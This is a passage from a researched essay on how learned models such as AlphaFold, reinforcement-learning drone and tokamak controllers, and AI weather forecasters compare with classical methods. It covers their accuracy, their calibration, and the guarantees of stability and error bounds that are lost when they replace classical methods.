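Predicting the structure of single proteins is now close to solved. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that entrants in the 2024 CASP16 experiment missed no folds, although irregular regions and shape changes caused by neighbouring chains remained hard. The organisers' summary, CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques*, describes a performance plateau elsewhere and calls antibody-target complexes a major failure area. For RNA and DNA, learned models were usually no better than classical approaches, and both failed badly when no related structure was known.

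CASP17, in 2026, focused on these weak areas, and 269 groups registered. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first for single proteins and for antibody complexes. Their system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects the best candidate. The rankings don't show how accurate the antibody predictions were, so they aren't enough to tell whether the plateau has ended.

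### Two measures of confidence

AlphaFold 2 gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. This is its estimate of the residue's lDDT, a measure of accuracy that researchers can calculate once they know the true structure. They take the true distances from the residue to its neighbours within 15 Å, find the share that the prediction reproduces to within each of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and average the four shares. If the shares are 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, the lDDT is 91. The network can learn to estimate this score because the true structures are available during training. A pLDDT of 91 therefore means that the expected lDDT is 91, not that the residue has a 91% chance of being in the right place.

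The lDDT measures only local distances. Many proteins consist of two or more compact parts, called domains, joined by flexible links. A prediction could have each domain right but place them at the wrong angle, with high pLDDT throughout. AlphaFold therefore also outputs a predicted aligned error for each pair of residues. This is the expected error, in ångströms, in one residue's position when the predicted and true structures are aligned on the other. In a two-domain protein, it might be 2 Å for pairs within a domain and 20 Å for pairs in different domains, which would indicate that the predicted angle between the domains is unreliable.

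On average, pLDDT is well calibrated. Jumper and colleagues compared it with the true score on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, and the line that best fitted the results was:

true score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A chain with a pLDDT of 90 scores about 88.6 on average. Individual chains vary around this average, and the correlation between pLDDT and score is 0.76. CASP's organisers report that model builders' estimates of their own accuracy have been consistently reliable for proteins.

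Users depend heavily on these confidence estimates because few predictions will ever have an experimental structure to compare with. AlphaFold predictions are available for about 200 million sequences. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an even larger open atlas from another model, ESMFold2.

### Errors at high confidence

Most tests compare a prediction with the structure that experimenters deposited in the PDB, which may itself contain mistakes. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) instead compared predictions with density maps, which are calculated from the X-rays a protein crystal scatters and show where its electrons are. They used 102 high-quality maps calculated without the deposited structures. The calculations started from AlphaFold predictions, so any bias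 should have favoured AlphaFold.

The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions and 0.86 for the deposited structures. Some predictions matched almost perfectly, while others had a stretch of chain in the wrong place despite a pLDDT above 90. The team also measured how far each residue was from its deposited position.

| pLDDT | Median error | Share of residues off by more than 2 Å |
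|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

AlphaFold's errors fall as its confidence rises, but even in the top band, one residue in ten is off by more than the width of an atom. Some of these errors come from a bend in the whole chain or a shifted domain, which pLDDT, a local score, isn't meant to detect. Proteins also change shape slightly with their surroundings. When the same protein formed two different kinds of crystal, the median difference between the two structures was 0.3 Å, half of AlphaFold's median error in the top band.

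For a clearer test of local accuracy, Terwilliger and colleagues attached AlphaFold's side chains to the experimental backbone, which removed the effect of bends and shifts. Among residues with moderate or high confidence, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the deposited structure, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the X-ray data. Between two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. Side chains matter to drug designers because they line the pockets where drugs bind. Of the 733 residues that the original publications discussed by name, 53 were incompatible, so errors were about as common in residues that biologists care about as elsewhere. The team recommends treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming details by experiment.

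### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, often when they bind to a partner. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues tested AlphaFold on 92 of these proteins in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024). Experimenters had deposited both folds of each protein before AlphaFold 2's final training, so the training data probably included them all. AlphaFold succeeded on a protein if its predictions included both folds.

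| Method | Proteins with both folds predicted, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard settings | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3, with binding partners where possible | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF (masks columns of the alignment) | 7 |
| AF-cluster (runs groups of related sequences separately) | 18 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

The combined total of 32 successes took more than 280,000 predicted structures. About 280,000 more predictions for seven other proteins, probably outside the training data, captured both folds of only one. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some of the 32 successes came from memorized training structures. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, reached a similar conclusion using CFold, a network of the same design trained on fewer structures.

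Keeping only the structures with the highest confidence scores would have made the results worse and discarded many correct predictions. About 30% of all AF-cluster's structures matched neither known fold, but among its most confident predictions the share was nearly 70%. When AlphaFold 2 had produced both folds, it gave the more stable one higher confidence only half the time.

Earlier studies had found alternative folds in more than a dozen protein families, and some researchers took this as a sign that AlphaFold had learned the energies involved in folding. Chakravarty and colleagues' results count against this. A separate method had found evolutionary evidence for both folds in the alignments of 56 of the proteins, but AlphaFold 2 missed one fold in 35 of these. A simpler explanation is that AlphaFold learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, which usually holds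 one shape for each protein. Known fold-switching proteins are so rare that failing on them hardly affects a benchmark average or the calibration line.

### Drugs, altered pockets and unfamiliar complexes

On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 Å of its true position in 80.5% of cases, and in 93.2% when researchers specified the binding pocket, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. A model could reach such scores by learning how atoms attract and repel each other, or by recognising proteins similar to those in its training data.

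*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) describes tests designed to separate these explanations. The researchers altered the residues in binding pockets so that the known ligand should no longer bind. They replaced them either with glycine, the smallest amino acid, to remove the side chains that hold the ligand, or with bulky phenylalanine, to fill the space it occupied. AlphaFold 3 and similar models often still put the ligand in the old pocket, even where its atoms would collide with the protein. The team concluded that the models may have overfitted to features of their training data.

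Co-folding models have to put the ligand somewhere, so placing it in the original pocket may not mean that the model predicts strong binding. This explanation is less convincing when atoms overlap, because any physical energy function would penalise the overlap. Drug companies rarely need predictions for artificial proteins like these, with every important residue in the pocket replaced, but they often need to know whether one mutation makes a virus or a tumour resistant to a drug. A model that barely responds to drastic changes is unlikely to be reliable on small ones.

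Tests on natural proteins support this conclusion. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy was higher for complexes more similar to the training data, whichever definition of success or subset of complexes was used. In CASP16, ligand predictions often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially where little related data existed. New drugs often involve unfamiliar molecules or pockets, so distribution shift is a common problem in drug discovery.

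Predictions with small errors can still help chemists find drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for new ligands that used both AlphaFold 2 structures and experimental ones. AlphaFold 2 had looked worse at reproducing known binding positions, but the two kinds of structure led to similar numbers of ligands, of similar quality. Chemists can test many candidates and need only a few to work.

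### What the energy terms explained

When Rosetta got a structure wrong, its developers could calculate the energy of the true structure and compare it with the energy of the predicted one. The search had failed if the true structure had the lower energy, but if the predicted structure did, the energy function was at fault, and the developers could compare the two energies term by term. They might find, for example, that the function rewarded tight packing too much and penalized burying a charged group too little.

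Part of this diagnosis is still possible. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* separates cases where a model never produced the right position from cases where it did but ranked another higher. Researchers can also use an old energy function to catch overlapping atoms in a new prediction. But no single weight in AlphaFold's network represents packing or charge, so when the model ranks the wrong structure higher, developers usually change the training data or the design and test again.

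The loss of assurance is smaller here than in navigation. Users could explain an error afterward from Rosetta's energy terms, but those terms didn't limit the error's size, and a low-energy structure could still be wrong. No regulator had certified Rosetta either. AlphaFold gives users a more accurate structure for an ordinary protein, and a better estimate of its error, than any physics-based program did. But the estimate can be wrong without warning for a protein that switches folds or an unfamiliar drug complex.

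### Experiments, trials and the US drug regulator

Structural biologists rely on experiments for assurance, and AlphaFold has made some of these experiments easier. To calculate a density map, crystallographers need information that the X-ray measurement loses, and they can recover it by starting from a similar structure. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that predictions have worked as starting structures in cases where every structure from the PDB had failed. Standard software uses pLDDT to weight each part of the prediction. Crystallographers then adjust the structure to fit the X-ray data, holding back a small share of the measurements to check the result, so they can catch an error in the prediction before anyone relies on it.

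In drug development, later tests provide the assurance. If a compound chosen using AlphaFold doesn't bind, a laboratory test should reveal this, with some time and money lost. A compound that does bind must still pass safety studies and clinical trials, which measure its effects on patients however the company found it. People can therefore check each output without knowing how the model works, although this takes years.

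The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes roughly the same distinction. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used in drug discovery or in office work such as drafting a submission. Under this guidance, a company would not need to justify using AlphaFold to find a compound, but it would have to show that a model used in place of some animal toxicity studies was credible for that purpose.

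The guidance sets out seven steps. The company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be, much as aviation's assurance levels depend on the effects of failure. The FDA took the main ideas behind the first three steps from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. For a learned model, the plan must also describe the training data and the training process.

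These recommendations are not legally binding or final. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a web page from 2026, still describes the guidance as a draft. It also lists ten broader principles that the agency and the European Medicines Agency published in January 2026 after writing them together. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported in July that the departure of the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer had left the future of its AI policy uncertain. In November, the FDA (2026) described a regulatory framework for the technology as a key priority.

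Excluding drug discovery makes sense for compounds that reach a trial, because the trial will test them. But if a false prediction leads a company to abandon a compound that would have worked, no trial takes place and the mistake may never be discovered.

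## How did learned controllers beat optimal control, and which guarantees went?

A controller sends commands straight to motors or magnets many times a second, so no one can test each output before relying on it, as a laboratory can with a predicted protein structure. Because a few bad commands can wreck the machine, control engineers developed ways to prove in advance that a system will settle where it should. Controllers trained by trial and error in simulation usually lack these proofs, but they now race drones faster than most engineered controllers, and researchers also use them on walking robots and experimental fusion plasmas.

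### Feedback, margins and Lyapunov functions

A feedback controller measures a system, compares the measurement with a target, issues a command that should shrink the error, and measures again. The altitude-hold formula in the first section does this with a command proportional to the error. Many industrial controllers add two more terms, which makes them PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controllers:

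command = a × error + b × accumulated error + c × rate of change of error

The accumulated term removes steady errors. In air sinking at 2 feet per second, the proportional formula left the aircraft 20 feet low. With the accumulated term added, the accumulated error would grow and raise the commanded climb until the aircraft returned to its target altitude.

Feedback can also make an error worse. If the aircraft responds late, the controller is correcting an error that has already changed, and it may overshoot by more each time. With the proportional formula and a lag of τ seconds, the oscillations grow once kτ exceeds π/2. The gain margin is the factor by which k could rise before that happens:

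gain margin = π / (2kτ)

With k = 0.1 per second and a lag of one second, the stability margin is 15.7. Raising k to 1 would cut the error from 20 feet to 2, but it would also cut the margin to 1.6, and engineers commonly want at least 2. The margin protects against mistakes in the model, because a loop with a margin of 2 stays stable until the aircraft responds twice as strongly as the engineers assumed.

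Engineers can also prove stability with a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling:

dV/dt < 0 everywhere except at the target

For the altitude loop without a lag, V can be the square of the error. Then dV/dt = −2k × error², which is negative for any nonzero error, so engineers know without simulation that the aircraft returns to its target altitude from any starting altitude. In more complicated systems, V may fall only in some region. If V falls at every state where it is below a value c, a system that starts in one of those states can never leave them.

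### Model predictive control

Optimal control chooses the commands that minimise a cost in a mathematical model of the system. For fast robots, engineers often use a form called model predictive control (MPC), which solves this problem many times a second:

minimise the sum, over the next N steps, of q(xₖ − tₖ)² + ruₖ²
subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) and any limits on x and u

Here x is the state of the system (such as position and speed), t is the target, u is the command and f is the model. The weights q and r set how much errors matter compared with effort. The computer sends only the first command, measures the new state and solves the problem again.

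In model predictive control (MPC), an engineer can write "stay a metre from the wall" as a limit, and the solver looks only for plans that obey it in the model. If the end of each plan meets suitable conditions, the minimum value of the objective is a Lyapunov function, so engineers can prove that the controller is stable.

### Reinforcement learning in simulation

Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a neural network, called the policy, to increase a numerical reward. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, used this reward for a drone that has to fly through a series of gates:

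reward = progress towards the next gate − 0.01 × rate of rotation

A drone that gets 0.2 metres closer in one time step while rotating at 5 radians per second receives a reward of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. Crashing subtracts 10 from the total reward and finishing adds 10. Later rewards count for less, so flying faster increases the total.

Training software flies hundreds of simulated drones in parallel, and most crash at first. After each batch, the software changes the network's weights so that commands followed by high total rewards become more likely. It needs only the recorded flights and rewards, so the reward can include sudden jumps, like the crash penalty, that many MPC solvers could not handle.

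A policy trained in a simulation with fixed physics may exploit details that differ on a real drone. Researchers counter this with domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics from flight to flight. Song and colleagues varied the air drag and the thrust the motors produce for a given command. The policy can't measure these values directly, so it has to work across the whole range.

### Why the learned racer won

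Song and colleagues compared their policy with two leading forms of optimal control. Trajectory tracking calculates the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and uses MPC to keep the drone at its planned position at each moment. Contouring control plans only a path, and MPC sets the speed along it. All three started from the same simple model of the drone. The table gives average lap times and success rates.

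| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, varied thrust and drag | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic aerodynamic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Optimal control was faster in the model it was designed for, but it failed much more often as conditions moved away from that model. Earlier teams had made both optimal control methods, trajectory tracking and contouring control, reliable on real drones by slowing them down. Trajectory tracking with a lower thrust limit took 6.12 seconds per lap, and contouring control tuned by an expert took about 5.8 seconds. The learned policy's lap was 13% shorter than the first and 8% shorter than the second.

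RL might have won because it is a better optimiser, or because it optimised a better objective. To find out, the team trained a policy to follow the planned trajectory, using the same cost as MPC. This policy followed the trajectory less accurately than MPC did, and both did badly in the realistic model. The team then trained a policy to maximise progress through the gates, this time without domain randomisation, and it still passed every gate in the realistic model. RL was the worse optimiser, so its advantage came from the objective.

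The fastest possible trajectory uses all the available thrust, leaving none for corrections. A drone flying at 20 metres per second that is 0.05 seconds late is a metre behind its target. Model predictive control (MPC) then steers the drone to catch up, and the drone may cut a corner and hit a gate. The learned policy does not track a timed trajectory, so it can take the best line through the next gate from the drone's current position.

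Song and colleagues also raced a policy against three champion pilots in June 2022. The policy, trained for ten minutes on a standard workstation, beat all of them. But external motion-capture cameras gave it almost perfect position estimates, which the pilots did not have.

### Races against human pilots

Swift, from the same Zurich laboratory, raced without that advantage, using only a camera, an IMU and an onboard computer. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) recorded flights on the real track beforehand and used them to correct the simulator's physics and sensor errors. Swift won 15 of 25 races against the same three champions and set the fastest time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four involved a collision with the opponent, four involved a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower.

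These races took place on a track where the researchers had collected their own data. In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, where the organisers set the track and banned motion capture. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's policy, which has three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) calls the win the first AI victory over a human pilot in an international drone race. The team's drone faced three former world champions, but crashes decided much of the contest. None of the three recorded a finishing time against it, and neither drone finished the final.

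Another entrant at the championship kept planning and control separate. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that this drone reached a top speed of 43 km/h in the solo time trial. The Delft drone reached about 100 km/h on the competition track. The two systems also used different vision software, so the difference in speed isn't due to the controller alone.

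A human won the next championship, in January 2026. Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* reports that a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi flew the fastest autonomous lap, in 12.03 seconds. But Minchan Kim beat the institute's drone 5–4 in a best-of-nine final. According to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, Kim often let the drone lead and flew cleanly until it crashed, and the drone clipped a gate in the last heat. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that unfamiliar lighting and disturbances from nearby drones could cause a loss of control.

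Learned controllers have had similar success with cars in simulation. *Race to Recovery* (2026) recounts how a policy achieved the first superhuman lap times in Gran Turismo, a realistic driving game, and calls RL the strongest demonstrated approach to controlling vehicles at the limit of their grip.

### Fusion plasmas and legged robots

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an electrically charged gas, hot enough for nuclear fusion. According to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), the plasma is hard to control because instabilities can grow within milliseconds. Engineers normally calculate the currents in the magnetic coils in advance and add separate PID controllers for the plasma's position and total current. Most systems also have an outer control loop for the plasma's shape, which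 relies on a real-time estimate calculated from magnetic sensors. Each new shape takes substantial engineering work.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced all of this with one network, which took over after a conventional controller had formed the plasma. The network reads about 90 sensors and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The team trained it in a simulator, randomly varying the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile. On TCV, a Swiss research tokamak, the typical error in the plasma's boundary was 0.75 centimetres, within the goal of 2 centimetres. The team also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second.

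The learned controller mainly saved design effort. Degrave and colleagues thought existing methods could probably have held the two plasmas too, but only with much more work. Their controller left steady errors in some quantities, of the kind that the integral term of a PID controller is designed to remove.

By 2026, researchers had applied RL to several other tokamaks. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work on machines in the United States, China, South Korea and Japan, some of it only in simulation. Engineered methods have advanced too. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) cites a 2025 paper as the first experimental control of plasma shape by MPC, three years after the learned controller. Other teams put neural networks inside more conventional controllers. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control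 via neural network emulators* (2026) describes such a controller on Britain's MAST Upgrade, in which networks rapidly calculate which combinations of coil currents will change the plasma's shape. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping on TCV with another neural-network controller but leaves routine operation to future work.

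Engineers of legged robots used to plan each footstep and then calculate the forces on the ground with a simplified model, often using model predictive control (MPC). Slippery or collapsing ground violates that model's assumptions. In *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a policy in simulation that walked a real four-legged robot over mud, snow and rubble. The training included none of these, so randomised simulation can prepare a policy for some conditions absent from its training. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard way to train walking robots, and some companies combine it with older methods. Since 2024, for example, Boston Dynamics has used a learned policy on its robot dog Spot to choose settings for an MPC controller.

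### What engineers can no longer calculate

Like the altitude-hold network, a racing policy has no k from which engineers could calculate a margin. Near a steady state, such as a hover, they can approximate the network with a linear formula and calculate a margin from that. But a racing drone is almost never in a steady state, and the approximation changes from moment to moment.

Randomised simulation gives a rougher measure of a learned controller's robustness than a gain margin does. Bahnam and colleagues varied every physical parameter by up to 30% and flew each of their networks 100 times in simulation. About 90% of the flights succeeded. The drone also stayed stable on its fastest real lap, although some measured forces went outside that range. These results are good evidence of robustness, but the success rate is an average over random combinations of parameters. It doesn't show how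 far a parameter can move before the loop fails, as a gain margin does.

The simulations also predicted real lap times much better than real crashes, because they didn't model errors in the vision system accurately. The network that won the solo time trial crashed in two of its seven real flights. Both times, hard manoeuvres had pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, which corrupted the drone's estimate of its position. The team fixed this by using an engineered physical model to estimate the acceleration whenever the sensor reached its limit.

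Engineers also lose the region that a Lyapunov function or an MPC limit would prove safe. RL usually handles such limits with penalties during training. Degrave and colleagues ended a simulated run and gave a large negative reward whenever the controller broke an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current. The policy learned to stay within these limits, but a penalty only makes a violation less likely.

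The third loss is the planned trajectory. Before a flight, an engineer can check how closely the plan passes each gate. During the flight, a growing gap between the plan and the drone's position is an early sign of trouble. Song and colleagues acknowledge that engineers favour separate planning and control partly because they can interpret each component's output. Their policy outputs only a thrust and three rotation rates for the next moment. It won because it had no trajectory to follow, which is also why engineers lose these checks.

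### Unseen tracks

Racing policies are also very specialised. In *Environment as Policy*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained one on a simple oval and tested it in simulation on six other tracks, where it failed every time. A contouring controller can follow a new path, though it may need retuning, while a policy like this needs complete retraining.

Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by varying the tracks during training. Moving the gates at random produced a policy that could fly two of the six test tracks, and so did a method Lee and colleagues had used to vary the terrain for their walking robot. The method Wang's team developed trains a second policy to move the gates. This second policy gets the most reward for tracks that are fairly hard but that the racing policy can partly complete, so the difficulty rises as the racing policy improves.

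| Track | Policy trained on that track alone | General policy, track unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 8 | 4.3 s | 4.7 s |
| Kidney | 4.3 s | 4.9 s |
| Big S | 9.2 s | 7.5 s |
| 3D Figure 8 | 5.0 s | 5.9 s |
| 3D Big S | 10.2 s | 9.8 s |
| Twist | 7.4 s | 10.2 s |

The general policy, which took 12 hours to train, completed all six tracks in every simulated trial. It then flew a real drone for nine laps of each track without crashing. It was usually slower than a policy trained for the specific track, by 37% on Twist, but it was faster on two tracks.

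This is an improvement, but nobody can calculate how far it extends. When the team made two gates slide from side to side by up to 2 metres at 0.6 metres per second, the policy succeeded in every flight. At 0.75 metres per second, it succeeded in only 31% of flights. The team found that limit by experiment, and another track or kind of movement would have its own limit.

### Doyle's counterexample

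Supporters of learned control can reply that the classical guarantees were weaker than they sounded, because a proof about a model does not apply to a drone that behaves differently. Trajectory tracking failed in every flight in Song and colleagues' realistic simulation, and Kaufmann and colleagues report that the performance of traditional racing methods "collapses when their assumptions are violated".

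In the 1970s, control theorists proved that a standard optimal controller, the linear-quadratic regulator, has generous stability margins if it can measure the complete state of the system. The loop stays stable even if the controller's gain falls by half or rises without limit. In practice, some of the state has to be estimated, usually with a Kalman filter, and many engineers hoped that the margins would survive. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (John Doyle, 1978) showed that the regulator has no guaranteed margins when combined with such a filter.

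Doyle proved this with a system that has only two state variables. If f is the strength of the regulator and d that of the filter, the loop becomes unstable when the actuator is stronger than the model assumes by a factor of more than

1 + 1/(f × d)

With f and d both equal to 10, the system becomes unstable if the actuator is just over 1% too strong. Increasing f and d brings this margin arbitrarily close to zero, even though each design is optimal for its model.

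Doyle's result shows that optimality doesn't guarantee robustness. But with an explicit model, engineers can calculate that a design has a 1% margin and reject it before building anything. Theorists later developed robust control, which proves stability for every model within a stated range of error. Engineers can then measure the real system to check whether it lies in that range. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for a racing policy.

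Optimal control has also narrowed the speed gap with RL. *Drone Racing*, a web page by the Robotics and Perception Group in Zurich, describes a 2024 version of contouring control called MPCC++. It confines the drone to a tunnel through the gates, corrects the physical model using data from real flights, and uses lap times to tune its settings. The group reports lap times similar to those of the best RL and a 100% success rate in simulation and on a real drone. Engineers can therefore reach racing speeds without giving up explicit limits, but those limits hold only as far as the model is accurate, and part of the model is now learned.

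### Learned certificates

Another approach keeps the learned controller and tries to restore the proof. Engineers have no general method for finding a Lyapunov function, so *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) trains one network as the controller and another as the Lyapunov function V. A separate program then searches a region for any state where V fails to fall. If it finds one, the method adds it to the training data and trains again. If it proves that none exists, V is a valid certificate for the region, however it was learned.

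Certifying a controller gets harder as the number of state variables grows. A program that divides the range of each variable into 20 parts and checks every combination would have to check 400 boxes for two variables, 64 million for six, and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for twelve. Real verification programs, covered in a later section, are much more efficient, but their work still grows quickly with the number of variables. In 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues certified a learned controller for a simulated drone that moves only in a vertical plane, which has six state variables. A drone flying freely has at least twelve, not counting those for its motors or camera. For larger systems, researchers often train a certificate and check it only on samples, which does not prove that it holds for every state.

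A learned certificate is also only valid for the equations used to check it. If the real drone has more drag or a weaker battery than those equations allow for, the proof does not cover it, as with a classical design. Researchers can extend the proof to cover a range of drag and thrust, but this makes verification harder.

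## Can learned weather models be trusted with storms they have never seen?

Weather forecasters have good equations for the atmosphere but no error bound like the one for strapdown navigation, because tiny errors in the starting conditions grow until they spoil the forecast. Their assurance comes instead from the equations, which rule out most physically impossible weather, and from comparing every forecast with the actual weather within days. Learned models now beat physics-based ones on most measures, but their assurance comes only from that comparison.

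### Equations on a grid

Numerical weather prediction divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a leading example, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). According to *MAUSAM* (2025), the 2022 version used boxes 9 kilometres wide for its single detailed forecast and 18 kilometres wide for its ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. A wider spread among these forecasts indicates greater uncertainty.

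A computer moves the weather forward a few minutes at a time. For the eastward wind u, the equation is roughly:

du/dt = fv − (1/ρ) × dp/dx + friction

Here v is the northward wind, f represents the Earth's rotation, ρ is the density of the air and dp/dx is the change in pressure with distance eastward. If the pressure falls by 1 hectopascal (hPa), about a thousandth of normal surface pressure, over 100 kilometres, the air gains about 3 metres per second in an hour, ignoring rotation and friction. Other equations conserve mass, energy and water, so air that leaves one box has to enter another. Computers solve these equations only approximately, but programmers can measure how much air or energy is lost.

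Many clouds and nearly all turbulence are smaller than a grid box, so specialists write formulas, called parametrisations, that estimate their average effect from the conditions in the box. They tune these formulas against observations, so even a physics-based forecast contains approximations that may fail in unusual weather.

Each forecast also needs an estimate of the present weather everywhere, called an analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the centre combines readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with its previous short-range forecast. This process is called data assimilation. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, searches for the starting state x that minimises:

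(x − b)²/B + the sum of (yₖ − hₖ(x))²/Rₖ

Here b is the short-range forecast, yₖ is each observation, and hₖ(x) is what the instrument should have read if the weather had started from x. B and Rₖ are error variances. For a single temperature with one direct reading, the answer is the weighted average a Kalman filter gives.

### Learning the next state from past weather

ECMWF has also run one fixed version of the IFS and its data assimilation over decades of old observations to produce ERA5, a continuous record of the global atmosphere. Most learned weather models train on this reanalysis.

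GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. Repeating this step forty times, each time starting from the previous output, gives a ten-day forecast. The network connects points around the globe in a graph and updates the values at each point using those at connected points. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the mean squared error against ERA5.

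GenCast, also from DeepMind, produces an ensemble by diffusion, the method AlphaFold 3 uses. Each random start leads to a different possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead. Each 12-hour step takes 39 runs of the network, according to Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* DeepMind's newer WeatherNext 2 takes one run per six-hour step. Its training minimises the continuous ranked probability score:

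score = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The x values are the ensemble's forecasts and y is the outcome. The first term falls as the forecasts get closer to the outcome. The second term rewards differences among the forecasts, so a network can't get the best score by producing the same average forecast every time.

ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), has a single-forecast version and a 51-member ensemble version. The ensemble version has 229 million parameters and was trained on 38 years of ERA5 and eight years of ECMWF's more recent analyses. In real-time use, AIFS starts from the 4D-Var analysis, as *AIFS* (2024) explains. A learned forecast therefore depends on the physics-based system for both its training data and its starting conditions. In November 2026, ECMWF described a real-time trial of a system that forecasts directly from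 observations, without an analysis.

### Accuracy, cost and use in 2026

Some of the largest gains are in forecasting tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) tested WeatherNext Cyclones, a model they trained on global weather and records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its average five-day position error was 230 kilometres, compared with 335 for GenCast and 370 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The ensemble's error passed 230 kilometres at about 3.75 days, so the learned model gave about 30 hours more warning at the same accuracy. In a test of general weather, WeatherNext Cyclones also beat the ensemble on 99.2% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time.

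AIFS outperforms the IFS for the vast majority of variables and lead times, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that a version of AIFS that also forecasts ocean waves reduced wave height errors by about 10%, equivalent to gaining roughly a day of lead time.

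*Beyond Resolution* (2025) describes AIFS as about 1,000 times more energy-efficient than conventional systems, with a ten-day forecast taking minutes. This efficiency allows larger ensembles, which are more likely to include rare outcomes. If the model gives a 1-in-500 outcome the right probability, that outcome has less than a 10% chance of appearing in an ensemble of 50, but about an 86% chance of appearing in one of 1,000.

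Weather services now use learned models routinely. ECMWF put the single version of AIFS into operation in February 2025 and the ensemble in July (ECMWF, 2025), and upgraded both, along with the IFS, on 12 May 2026. The US National Hurricane Center has used DeepMind's cyclone model in its official forecasts since 2025. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana in October 2026, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Britain's Met Office is developing a model called FastNet with the Alan Turing Institute. ECMWF is also testing software that runs learned forecasts on desktop-like machines, so smaller institutions may not need a supercomputer (Remete, 2026, *Forecast-in-a-Box*).

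### Missing balances and smoothed extremes

Models such as GraphCast have no equation that conserves mass or energy. They learn such relationships only as far as the training data and the error score encourage them to. One way to check is to test a forecast against a formula that real storms obey. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy:

g × dZ/dr = V²/r + fV

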